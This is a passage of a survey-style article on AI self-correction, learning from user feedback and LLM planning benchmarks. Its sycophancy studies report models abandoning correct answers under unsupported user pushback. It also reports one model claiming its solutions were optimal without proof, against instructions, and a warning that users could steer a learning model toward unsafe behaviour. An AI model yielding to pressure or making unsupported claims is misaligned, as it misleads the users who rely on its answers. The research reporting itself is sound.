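In a task with many steps, starting over wastes the steps that went well. *R3L* (Weijie Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model look for where it went wrong. After each attempt, the model reads the record of its actions and the environment's responses. It then classifies the outcome, explains the cause, suggests an improvement and names the turn where the problem began, called the pivot. Unless it judges the attempt fully successful, it restarts from the pivot with its own advice in the prompt.

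In one ALFWorld task, an agent looking for a keychain spent 25 steps returning to places it had already searched. None of its actions was invalid, so the agent chose the beginning as the pivot and advised itself to search systematically. On the retry, it found the keychain at the fourth step and finished in eight steps.

For training, R3L joins the original steps before the pivot to the new steps after it and removes the advice. The model therefore learns to act well without a hint. Credit goes only to the steps from the pivot onward, in both the original attempt and the retry, because the earlier steps are identical and can't explain why one did better. R3L also gives successes extra weight. If $A$ is the usual GRPO advantage, $R$ an attempt's reward and $R_{\max}$ the highest reward in its group, the new advantage is

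$$\hat A=\begin{cases}3 & \text{if } R=R_{\max},\\ 3A & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and } R<R_{\max},\\ A & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This keeps many failures from outweighing a few successes. Read literally, it would also give an advantage of 3 to every attempt in a group where all failed, so a trainer would have to leave such groups out.

The next table gives three models' average rewards on ALFWorld, where the reward is the share of tasks completed, and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Weijie Shi and colleagues also ran Reflect, Retry, Reward and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which Bensal and colleagues had not done.

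| Model and training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 | 0.366 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Reflect, Retry, Reward | 0.878 | 0.559 | 0.347 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, R3L | 0.928 | 0.663 | 0.385 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 0.933 | 0.709 | 0.378 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Reflect, Retry, Reward | 0.942 | 0.723 | 0.356 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R3L | 0.948 | 0.757 | 0.403 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 0.912 | 0.695 | 0.368 |
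| Qwen3-4B, Reflect, Retry, Reward | 0.938 | 0.724 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-4B, R3L | 0.962 | 0.746 | 0.398 |

R3L scores highest in every comparison, but its lead over GRPO is at most 5.1 points, except with the smallest model on ALFWorld. GRPO outscored Reflect, Retry, Reward on ALFWorld with Llama-3.2-3B, 0.521 to 0.495. Reflect, Retry, Reward beat GRPO in 16 of 27 comparisons, which include six sets of math problems, so rewarding reflections has no consistent advantage over rewarding answers.

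The large gain on ALFWorld is also uncertain. A second table in the paper, apparently for the same set-up, lists GRPO at 0.780 instead of 0.720 and Reflect, Retry, Reward at 0.812 instead of 0.878. Removing reflection and retries from R3L lowered its score from 0.928 to 0.894 in one comparison. In another comparison, GRPO with only the extra weight on successes scored 0.807. Reflection may therefore add between 3 and 12 points.

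Models got better at finding the pivot during training. On ALFWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model's choice was within one step of the reference label 57% of the time early in training and 76% late in training. The retry succeeded 85% of the time when the pivot was right and 43% when it was wrong. Weijie Shi and colleagues conclude that finding the pivot accurately causes the retry to succeed, but the gap may also arise because obvious mistakes are easier to find and to fix. Restarting from randomly chosen points would be a better test.

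The method also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. A simulated kitchen can do this during training, but an agent that has sent an email can't undo it.

### Feedback that locates the error

Programming suits this kind of correction because a failed run usually produces an error message or a test result. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models on 81 optimization problems, such as cutting material into the lengths customers ordered while wasting little of it. Each agent had to write a program that split the problem into parts using a prescribed method. The program had to finish within a minute and come within 1% of the best solution, and a language model read the code to judge whether it followed the method.

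After a failure, an agent either started afresh or diagnosed the failure from its code, the output and the judge's comments, and then used the diagnosis to revise that code. Agents succeeded in 66% of retries with a diagnosis, compared with 39% of fresh starts. The gap reflects the value of both the diagnosis and keeping the old code.

The detail in the feedback mattered a great deal. When the judge had rejected the method and explained why, the next attempt with a diagnosis passed every check in 41 of 44 cases. Most of the remaining failures were programs whose solutions weren't good enough, and the only feedback on those was that the result had to improve.

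Claude Sonnet 5 accounts for much of the difference between fresh starts and retries with a diagnosis. It wrote 92 of the 108 programs that the judge rejected, all 92 of them for calling a solution optimal without proof. The instructions prohibited this, but the agent repeated the mistake on fresh starts because it never saw the judge's objection. Given ten tries, nine of the 12 models solved every problem with fresh starts alone, and ten did so with diagnoses.

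An error message doesn't always mean the model made a mistake, since a tool can also time out or return garbage. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, logged 177,700 tool responses from agents on nine benchmarks, and 14% of them were errors. They also report that on simulated customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 61% when tools returned faulty results, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 73% to 57%.

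They then trained Qwen3-8B to recover from such faults. As in R3L, they restored the environment to the point just before a mistake, gave the model a hint, kept the continuations that succeeded and removed the hint. Training raised the share of tasks the model solved from 26.2% to 62.1% with working tools, and from 14.1% to 38.4% with faulty ones. Faulty tools still reduced the number of tasks it solved by 38%, compared with 46% before training, so the training made the model much better at the tasks but only somewhat less sensitive to bad feedback.

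## Can users' comments guide a model's corrections?

An error message comes from a program, so it is usually accurate about whatever the program checks. A user's comment can contain more, such as the right answer or a requirement that no test covers, but it can also be vague or wrong. Within a conversation, a model can use the comment to revise its answer without changing its parameters. A developer can later train the model on many such exchanges, which changes how it answers other users.

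### How much a comment adds

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code, mathematics and logic. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. A model then revised each flawed answer with and without a simulated user's comment explaining how to fix the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without the comment and 95.6% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 42.7% without the comment and 77.9% with it (the paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8%).

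They also tried less informative comments on a smaller sample.

| Comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only says that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, about a third of the gain came from learning that something was wrong. The rest came from information about the error, so the full gain mostly measures how well a model follows someone else's correction. When the planted error reversed cause and effect, telling Gemini only that something was wrong lowered the share of errors it fixed from 84.8% to 79.6%.

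Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took 1,000 comments from real conversations, leaving out matters of personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. With the comment, Gemini fixed 89% of the problems, up from 70% without it, and Qwen fixed 53%, up from 26%.

These figures are much less certain than those for planted errors. A model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and the researchers compared a sample of its judgments with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real comments, which often don't contain enough information to tell whether a revision is right. The test also favors the revision written with the comment in view, because revisions are judged on whether they address the comment.

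### Judges that miss the correction

Developers often compare two answers by asking a model which is better. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged Gemini 3 Flash's revisions for the real conversations, it preferred the revision written without the user's comment in 55.4% of cases and the one written with it in 32.5%. Both revisions may have fixed the problem, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake.

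The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the revision with the comment had fixed the problem and the revision without it hadn't. In the real conversations, the judge picked the corrected answer in 34% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. Because kappa was low, some of these apparent misjudgments may be errors in deciding which revisions were correct. The planted errors provide firmer evidence. For Gemini 3 Flash, the judge picked the corrected answer 54.6% of the time and the flawed one 39.0%, and called the rest ties.

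A likely reason is that judges miss the same errors that models fail to fix alone. Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error itself without a comment, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed one. Revisions made without comments also contained more stylistic changes, which the judge seems to have favored. A developer who relies on such a judge in training may therefore discard the corrections that most needed users' comments.

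### When good advice doesn't work

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models near-ideal comments and up to ten attempts at each problem. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the comments after seeing the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter then removed the final answer from the comments. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Llama models, improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, even the best models ended 15 to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached had they fully used the sound comments. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3 to 8%.

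Detailed comments helped. With them, Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The difference amounts to eight of the 30 problems.

Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that Claude still hadn't solved. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, o4-mini classified 62.8 to 100% of the failures as "feedback resistance", meaning that Claude had received clear and accurate feedback but hadn't used it successfully. The researchers found no sign that overconfidence, familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps explained this. Different models got stuck on different questions. Rejecting answers that a model had already tried raised accuracy, but some problems remained unsolved.

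The word "resistance" may be misleading, because a model can accept advice and still be unable to act on it. One task required models to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16, and none got more than 20% right after ten rounds. Identifying the wrong step doesn't help much if the model can't do the arithmetic. Lack of ability is a less convincing explanation on multiple-choice questions, where models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out.

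These results are consistent with the high repair rates for planted errors, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues started from answers with one small flaw and supplied the fix, while Jiang and colleagues started from failed solutions and withheld the answer. Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Giving in to a mistaken comment

Models can also change a right answer too easily. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them advice supposedly from a second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. The researchers made up the advice, so they could decide whether it agreed with the first model's choice.

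Bayes' rule gives the proper response. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7}\approx 0.63,$$

so it should keep its answer. When Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, couldn't see its first answer, disagreement lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, on average. A drop that large would leave the model in this example only 37% sure, and it would switch. Agreement had close to the proper effect.

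In an ordinary conversation, the model can see its earlier answer. Gemma changed its answer in 39.2% of disagreements when that answer was visible, and in 85.0% when it was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence without good reason, while disagreement still affected it about twice as much as it should have. These two biases roughly offset each other, leaving Gemma slightly too confident on average, so the study doesn't show that models generally yield too much. The advice was also presented as coming from a model, not a user.

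*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested an uninformative user comment, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", on multiple-choice questions. The results for two Qwen models depended on how long their replies could be.

| Model and reply limit | First accuracy | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
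| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 96 tokens | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,024 tokens | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |

Lee concludes that a challenge helps a model correct itself if the model has room to reason. However, the models gave their first answers as a single letter, with no written reasoning, so the gain might come mostly from chain of thought rather than the challenge. A run in which the models reasoned at length without being challenged would have separated the two effects. The table does show that even with long replies, these models abandoned about one in eight of their correct answers for no reason.

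A model's agreement with the user is also a poor sign that it has changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones.

Ideally, a model would ignore unsupported disagreement and respond to evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested these two behaviors separately. When a model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a passage supporting the right one, presented either as a reference note or as something the user thought. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

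| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected, reference note | Wrong answers corrected, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The same evidence worked less well when it seemed to come from the user, but users who offered no evidence still led all four models to abandon right answers.

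Training a model to stand firm can make this worse. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the share of right answers it abandoned fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when given evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Training for both goals at once reduced this trade-off but didn't remove it. Lee found a similar trade-off when adjusting Qwen3-4B's internal activity. With short replies, one adjustment stopped the model from abandoning any right answers but also cut its correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. Abbasloo and Cheng's model, which kept more of its right answers but accepted fewer valid objections, may have had the same problem.

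### What users write, when they write anything

Most users don't explain how to fix an error. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis that found feedback in only about 4% of a million ChatGPT conversations. Much of it was vague, such as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural". They interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to good feedback, including the difficulty of verifying a model's output. Twenty people then tried an interface designed to lower these barriers and gave better feedback, more often, than with ordinary ChatGPT. So vague comments partly result from how chat programs work.

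Estimates of how often users give feedback depend heavily on the definition. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counted a message as feedback if the user tried a request again and added a clarification or a criticism, whether explicit or implicit. By that definition, 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations, contained feedback. Even a small percentage would provide a lot of training data if developers can separate useful comments from misleading ones.

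### Training on users' replies

Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite unsatisfactory answers using the user's next message. They removed rewrites that a reward model scored below the originals, then trained Llama on preference pairs in which each remaining rewrite was preferred to its original. The training prompts also contained a summary of the user's general preferences.

To find out what the comments contributed, the researchers trained another copy on new answers that the model wrote without seeing the comment or its earlier answer. In the first test in the table, a model judge compares answers with ChatGPT's originals from the viewpoint of a particular user. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard also use model judges, but those judges don't take a particular user's viewpoint.

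| Test | Before training | Rewrites without comments | Rewrites with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-specific test | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement didn't require the comments. They added 5.7 points on the user-specific test and about a point or less on the others, though judges that overlook corrections might understate the comments' value. Filtering mattered more, since without it, training on rewrites with comments improved on the original model by only about 3 points.

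For reasoning, Jin and colleagues used 10,000 faulty solutions to math problems. A simulated user pointed to the faulty step with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but didn't supply a correction. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four math, science and general-knowledge benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. This is promising, but the comments relied on human annotators who had checked every step, which most users don't do. The paper doesn't report a comparison with rewrites made without comments in this experiment. As with ScRPO, the benchmarks measure first attempts, not self-correction.

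### Scoring each word in hindsight

The method that Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, propose needs no rewrite and no reward model. It compares how probable the model finds its own answer before and after seeing the user's reply. Suppose the model gives a token of the answer probability $p$ based on the text before it, and probability $q$ when the user's next message is added to the prompt. The token's score is

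$$A=\log\frac{q}{p}.$$

The score is positive if the reply makes the token more probable and negative if the reply makes it less probable. Training uses the score as the token's advantage. This is called self-distillation because the model learns to imitate what it would have written if it had known the user's reaction.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only". The first three tokens might score as follows (the probabilities are invented).

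| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |

Training makes "YES" slightly more probable and the comma much less probable, so the model is more likely to stop after "YES" next time. The simple reinforcement learning in the apple problem gave every token of an answer the same advantage. Here, because of the objection, most of the negative advantage falls on the comma, where the answer should have ended.

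Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. They also trained Qwen3-8B on a random selection of the same size. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, selected | Qwen3-8B, selected | Qwen3-8B, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
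| IFEval | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

The only large gain was Qwen3-4B's on AlpacaEval. On the hard prompts, which are mostly math and code, scores fell in two of the three cases. Two Olmo models gained at most 1.8 points on any test. The method seems better at teaching models to follow instructions and write in a preferred way than at teaching them to solve problems.

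The method copes fairly well with irrelevant replies. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the scores for the email's tokens were close to zero. Mistaken replies are a greater danger, because a model swayed by a false objection will lower the probability of its right answer. In one experiment, a simulated user reversed their preferences after 250 exchanges, and the model soon reversed its style too. This is desirable for style, but the method can't distinguish a change of taste from a false correction. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could exploit the method to steer a model toward unsafe behavior.

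### Learning on the job

Errors can accumulate if a model keeps learning from its users. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this with very small Qwen3 models, of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model worked on tasks by day and trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 simulated lives of up to a year each.

On the simulated store WebShop, models that learned from the true outcomes averaged 63 points out of 100 after 14 days, compared with 14 for models that didn't learn. Models that judged their own work while reading the user's comments averaged 23. In a longer run, such models peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

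Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge attempts from the user's reaction alone, but it scored some polite reactions to failed attempts as successes. It gave its top score to "thank you so much for trying to help me!", written by a shopper who had received nothing. Three of five lives collapsed after learning from failed attempts like this one on the first night. An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five lives scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the scores of lives that learned from true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had found only about two usable examples a day, but Kongsilp didn't establish whether this caused the decline.

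Across 97 of the WebShop lives, final scores tended to be lower when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, since a model that has collapsed produces little except failures. The first night is a better test because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that relied on a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 points or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28 points, and that life never accepted any attempt to learn from.

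A careful judge can't help when users don't know whether the task succeeded. In τ²-bench's simulated customer-service tasks, the customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often thanked the agent for changes it hadn't made or had made wrongly. Of the conversations the improved judge accepted, 80% were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Even with the true outcomes as feedback, it fell to 13%, so bad feedback wasn't the only problem.

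### Instructions, style or plans?

Kongsilp's study is the only one of these that tests agents on tasks with many steps. Its gains on WebShop are weak evidence of planning, because the small model learned to finish purchases rather than choose better products. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, but the average purchase matched the request slightly less well (63 points, down from 67).

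The retail tasks on τ²-bench come closer to planning, since success requires 4 to 16 correct tool calls. Learning from customers' reactions did not improve performance on them. The smaller model's success rate stayed at 5%, and the larger model's fell from 11% to 3%, though with only 40 test tasks and three lives, that drop could be due to chance.

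## Can current models find valid plans?

Shopping and customer-service tests mix planning with other skills, such as working out what a user wants and operating a web page. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI that predates language models, test planning separately, using formal tasks in which a program can check every step.

### Three blocks and a checker

Suppose a table holds three blocks, A, B and C. C sits on A, and B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A mechanical hand can hold one block at a time.

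A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "C is on A" and "the hand is empty". Every action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, the hand can put down C only if it is holding C. Afterwards, C is on the table and clear (with nothing on top of it), the hand is empty, and "the hand is holding C" is no longer true. Researchers usually write this in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

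| Action | Preconditions | Stacks afterwards, bottom block first | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | AC, B | empty |
| Unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | A, B | C |
| Put down C | holding C | A, B, C | empty |
| Pick up B | B on table, B clear, hand empty | A, C | B |
| Stack B on C | holding B, C clear | A, CB | empty |
| Pick up A | A on table, A clear, hand empty | CB | A |
| Stack A on B | holding A, B clear | CBA | empty |

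A checking program applies the actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ one by one from the starting state $s_0$. The plan is valid if, at every step $i$,

$$\mathrm{pre}(a_i)\subseteq s_{i-1},\qquad s_i=\big(s_{i-1}\setminus\mathrm{del}(a_i)\big)\cup\mathrm{add}(a_i),$$

and the last state $s_n$ contains every fact in the goal. In words: the preconditions hold when each action happens, and the action then deletes the facts it makes false and adds the ones it makes true. A plan that begins by picking up A fails immediately, because C is on top of it.

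A valid plan can be longer than necessary. For example, someone might clear A, stack it on B straight away, and then have to take it off again to move B onto C, which takes ten actions instead of six. In these puzzles, planning researchers call a plan optimal if no shorter one exists. Finding some valid plan is easy, because one can put every block on the table and build the towers from the bottom up. Finding a shortest plan means working out which of those moves to skip, and the number of possible arrangements grows quickly, from 13 with three blocks to almost 59 million with ten.

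### The case that models can't plan

In *PlanBench* (2022), Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues translated tasks like this one into English, converted the models' answers back into formal plans and checked them with a program. GPT-4, which they added in a later version, solved 206 of 600 block puzzles, or 34.3%. An older model, InstructGPT, solved 6.8%. GPT-4 was also poor at related skills. Given a sequence of actions, it worked out the resulting state only 31.8% of the time.

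Valmeekam and colleagues also disguised the tasks by replacing the names of objects, facts and actions with misleading words or random strings. The rules stay the same, so this doesn't affect a classical planner, a program that searches systematically for a plan, but language models did much worse. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus, given no worked example, solved 59.3% of the ordinary block puzzles and none of the 600 disguised ones. With one worked example, GPT-4's score fell from 34.3% to 4.3%.

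They concluded that models retrieve approximate plans from their training data instead of reasoning them out. On their account, other researchers had mistaken general knowledge about planning for the ability to plan. For instance, a model can write a sensible outline for a wedding, but nobody runs it through a checker, and the steps may conflict when someone carries them out. They also argued that a system that takes constant time to produce each token can't be reasoning in a principled way.

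Models spend constant time on each token, but this is weak evidence that they can't plan, because a model that writes a longer chain of thought does more computation. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that this changes the original prompt, but the model writes the extra text itself. The tasks disguised with misleading words are better evidence. They show that the models of 2024 depended heavily on familiar names, though a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model isn't reasoning, since people would also make more mistakes if every word in a puzzle were misleading.

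Kambhampati and colleagues proposed pairing models with outside verifiers, which they call LLM-Modulo. The model suggests a plan, and one or more checkers either accept it or return criticism, ranging from "try again" to a list of every error. Because a checker must approve every plan, the system never returns an invalid one as long as the formal description of the task is correct, but it may still fail to find a plan. With up to 15 rounds of criticism, success rose to 82% on block puzzles and 70% on a package-delivery task, but only to about 10% on disguised versions of the block puzzles, where the models rarely suggested anything close to a valid plan. Part of these gains may have come from repeated sampling, since 15 rounds also give the model many more tries.

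By 2025, the best models could find valid plans for many tasks, but not reliably. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave 93 tasks to nine models released between June 2024 and February 2025. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, each solved 63.4%. The classical planner Fast Downward solved 97.85% with ten minutes per task.

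| Domain | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 3.7, thinking | o1 | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Running an elevator | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Taking satellite images | 20 | 85% | 70% | 100% |
| Mixing drinks | 14 | 7.1% | 28.6% | 100% |
| Tidying a house | 19 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 89.5% |

The models did badly on tasks where actions interfere with one another. In the bartending tasks, for example, a robot can hold only one object at a time and needs a clean, empty glass for each drink. Nearly all the models did well on the elevator tasks, with or without reasoning training, so Goebel and Zips suspected that the models had seen many such tasks in training.

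### New tasks, no tools

The next generation of models could plan, despite the earlier claim that models can't. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, or 360 in total. The tasks are much harder than PlanBench's block puzzles, which have at most five blocks and can all be solved in 16 actions or fewer. The new block puzzles have up to 477 blocks.

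Corrêa and colleagues gave each model the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The model had one attempt and no tools, and they tested its plan with VAL, a standard checker. They compared the models with three classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, and gave each planner 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for Scorpion Maidu, the best of the planners. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as the 204 solved by LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use as a baseline. GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The table also gives results for "disguised" tasks, in which random strings replace all the names.

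| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
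| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is small. It solved four more Transport tasks with disguised names than with ordinary ones. The disguise is unlikely to have helped, so results from single attempts probably vary by a few tasks per domain. The planners also have different strengths. The best scores in each domain add up to 253 tasks, so running all three planners would have solved at least that many.

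Gemini gained most of its advantage in Childsnack and Spanner, and Corrêa and colleagues note that models do particularly well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, an agent can pick up every tool on its way to a gate and then tighten the nuts there. A model that finds this procedure can apply it to all 45 tasks, whereas a classical planner searches each task from scratch. Sokoban has no such procedure, since the agent can push boxes but not pull them, and one wrong push can make the goal impossible. No model solved more than 15 Sokoban tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

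Planning with a language model also takes far more computing resources. The classical planners run on a single processor core and typically solve a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. A classical planner is usually the sensible first choice for a task already written in PDDL. Language models are more useful when the task is described in ordinary language or nobody has written down the rules.

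These results also don't weaken the case for outside verifiers. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on almost a third of the tasks, and a user without a checker couldn't easily have told which ones. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the scores probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### Do the names still matter?

With the names disguised, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks, a drop of 5.7%. GPT-5 solved 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer, while GPT-4.1 went from solving 20 tasks to none. So the models still use the meaning of names, but the best one hardly depends on it.

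Gemini's reasoning traces show that it consistently recognized the disguised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport domains from their rules alone, but never the other four. Disguising the domains reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success came mainly from remembering the domains, it should have lost more tasks in the ones it didn't recognize. The equal losses are good evidence against pure retrieval, although a model may use a remembered strategy without mentioning where it comes from.

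Gemini also wrote much longer chains of thought for disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Names made a much larger difference to the model tested in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), which renamed a growing share of the facts in block puzzles while leaving the rules and the shortest plans unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the ordinary names to 40% with every name replaced. The model never refused a task, but it wrote more actions that were badly formed or impossible in the current state.

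One way to save money is to send easy tasks to a language model and hard ones to a classical planner. Debnath and colleagues found that an old heuristic can estimate difficulty without solving the task. The heuristic ignores the fact that actions can make facts false, and its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan. But two tasks with shortest plans of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a language model if one has unfamiliar names, so a good router also needs data on how that particular model performs.

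### Did reinforcement learning cause the jump?

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 likely does much better than GPT-4.1 because it was trained on problems that require reasoning. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't controlled. OpenAI may also have changed the pretraining data, the model's size and much else. The prompt also asked for "only the plan", so GPT-4.1 probably wrote little or no chain of thought, while GPT-5 reasons before it answers. The improvement therefore combines the effects of reinforcement learning and of writing out steps at all. DeepSeek-R1's score shows that another model with this kind of training can solve many of the tasks, but the study has no score for R1's base model.

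Goebel and Zips tested the effect of longer reasoning more directly by running Claude Sonnet 3.7 with and without extended thinking. The model solved 59 of the 93 tasks with it and 54 without. Four of the five extra tasks were block puzzles. In both cases the prompt asked the model to explain its strategy and give a reason for each action, so the difference measures the effect of additional reasoning rather than the effect of reasoning at all.

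Prompting seems to matter less than the choice of model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on tasks written in ordinary language and checked their plans against a hidden PDDL description. Chain-of-thought prompts and prompts to plan before solving raised success by up to 20 points for three models, but no prompting strategy helped Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Success varied more between models than between prompting strategies or agent designs. We would expect this if training were decisive, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning in particular is responsible.

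Even if reinforcement learning caused the improvement, self-correction may have contributed little. None of these studies measured how often a model fixed a bad step before giving its final plan.

### Long plans and state tracking

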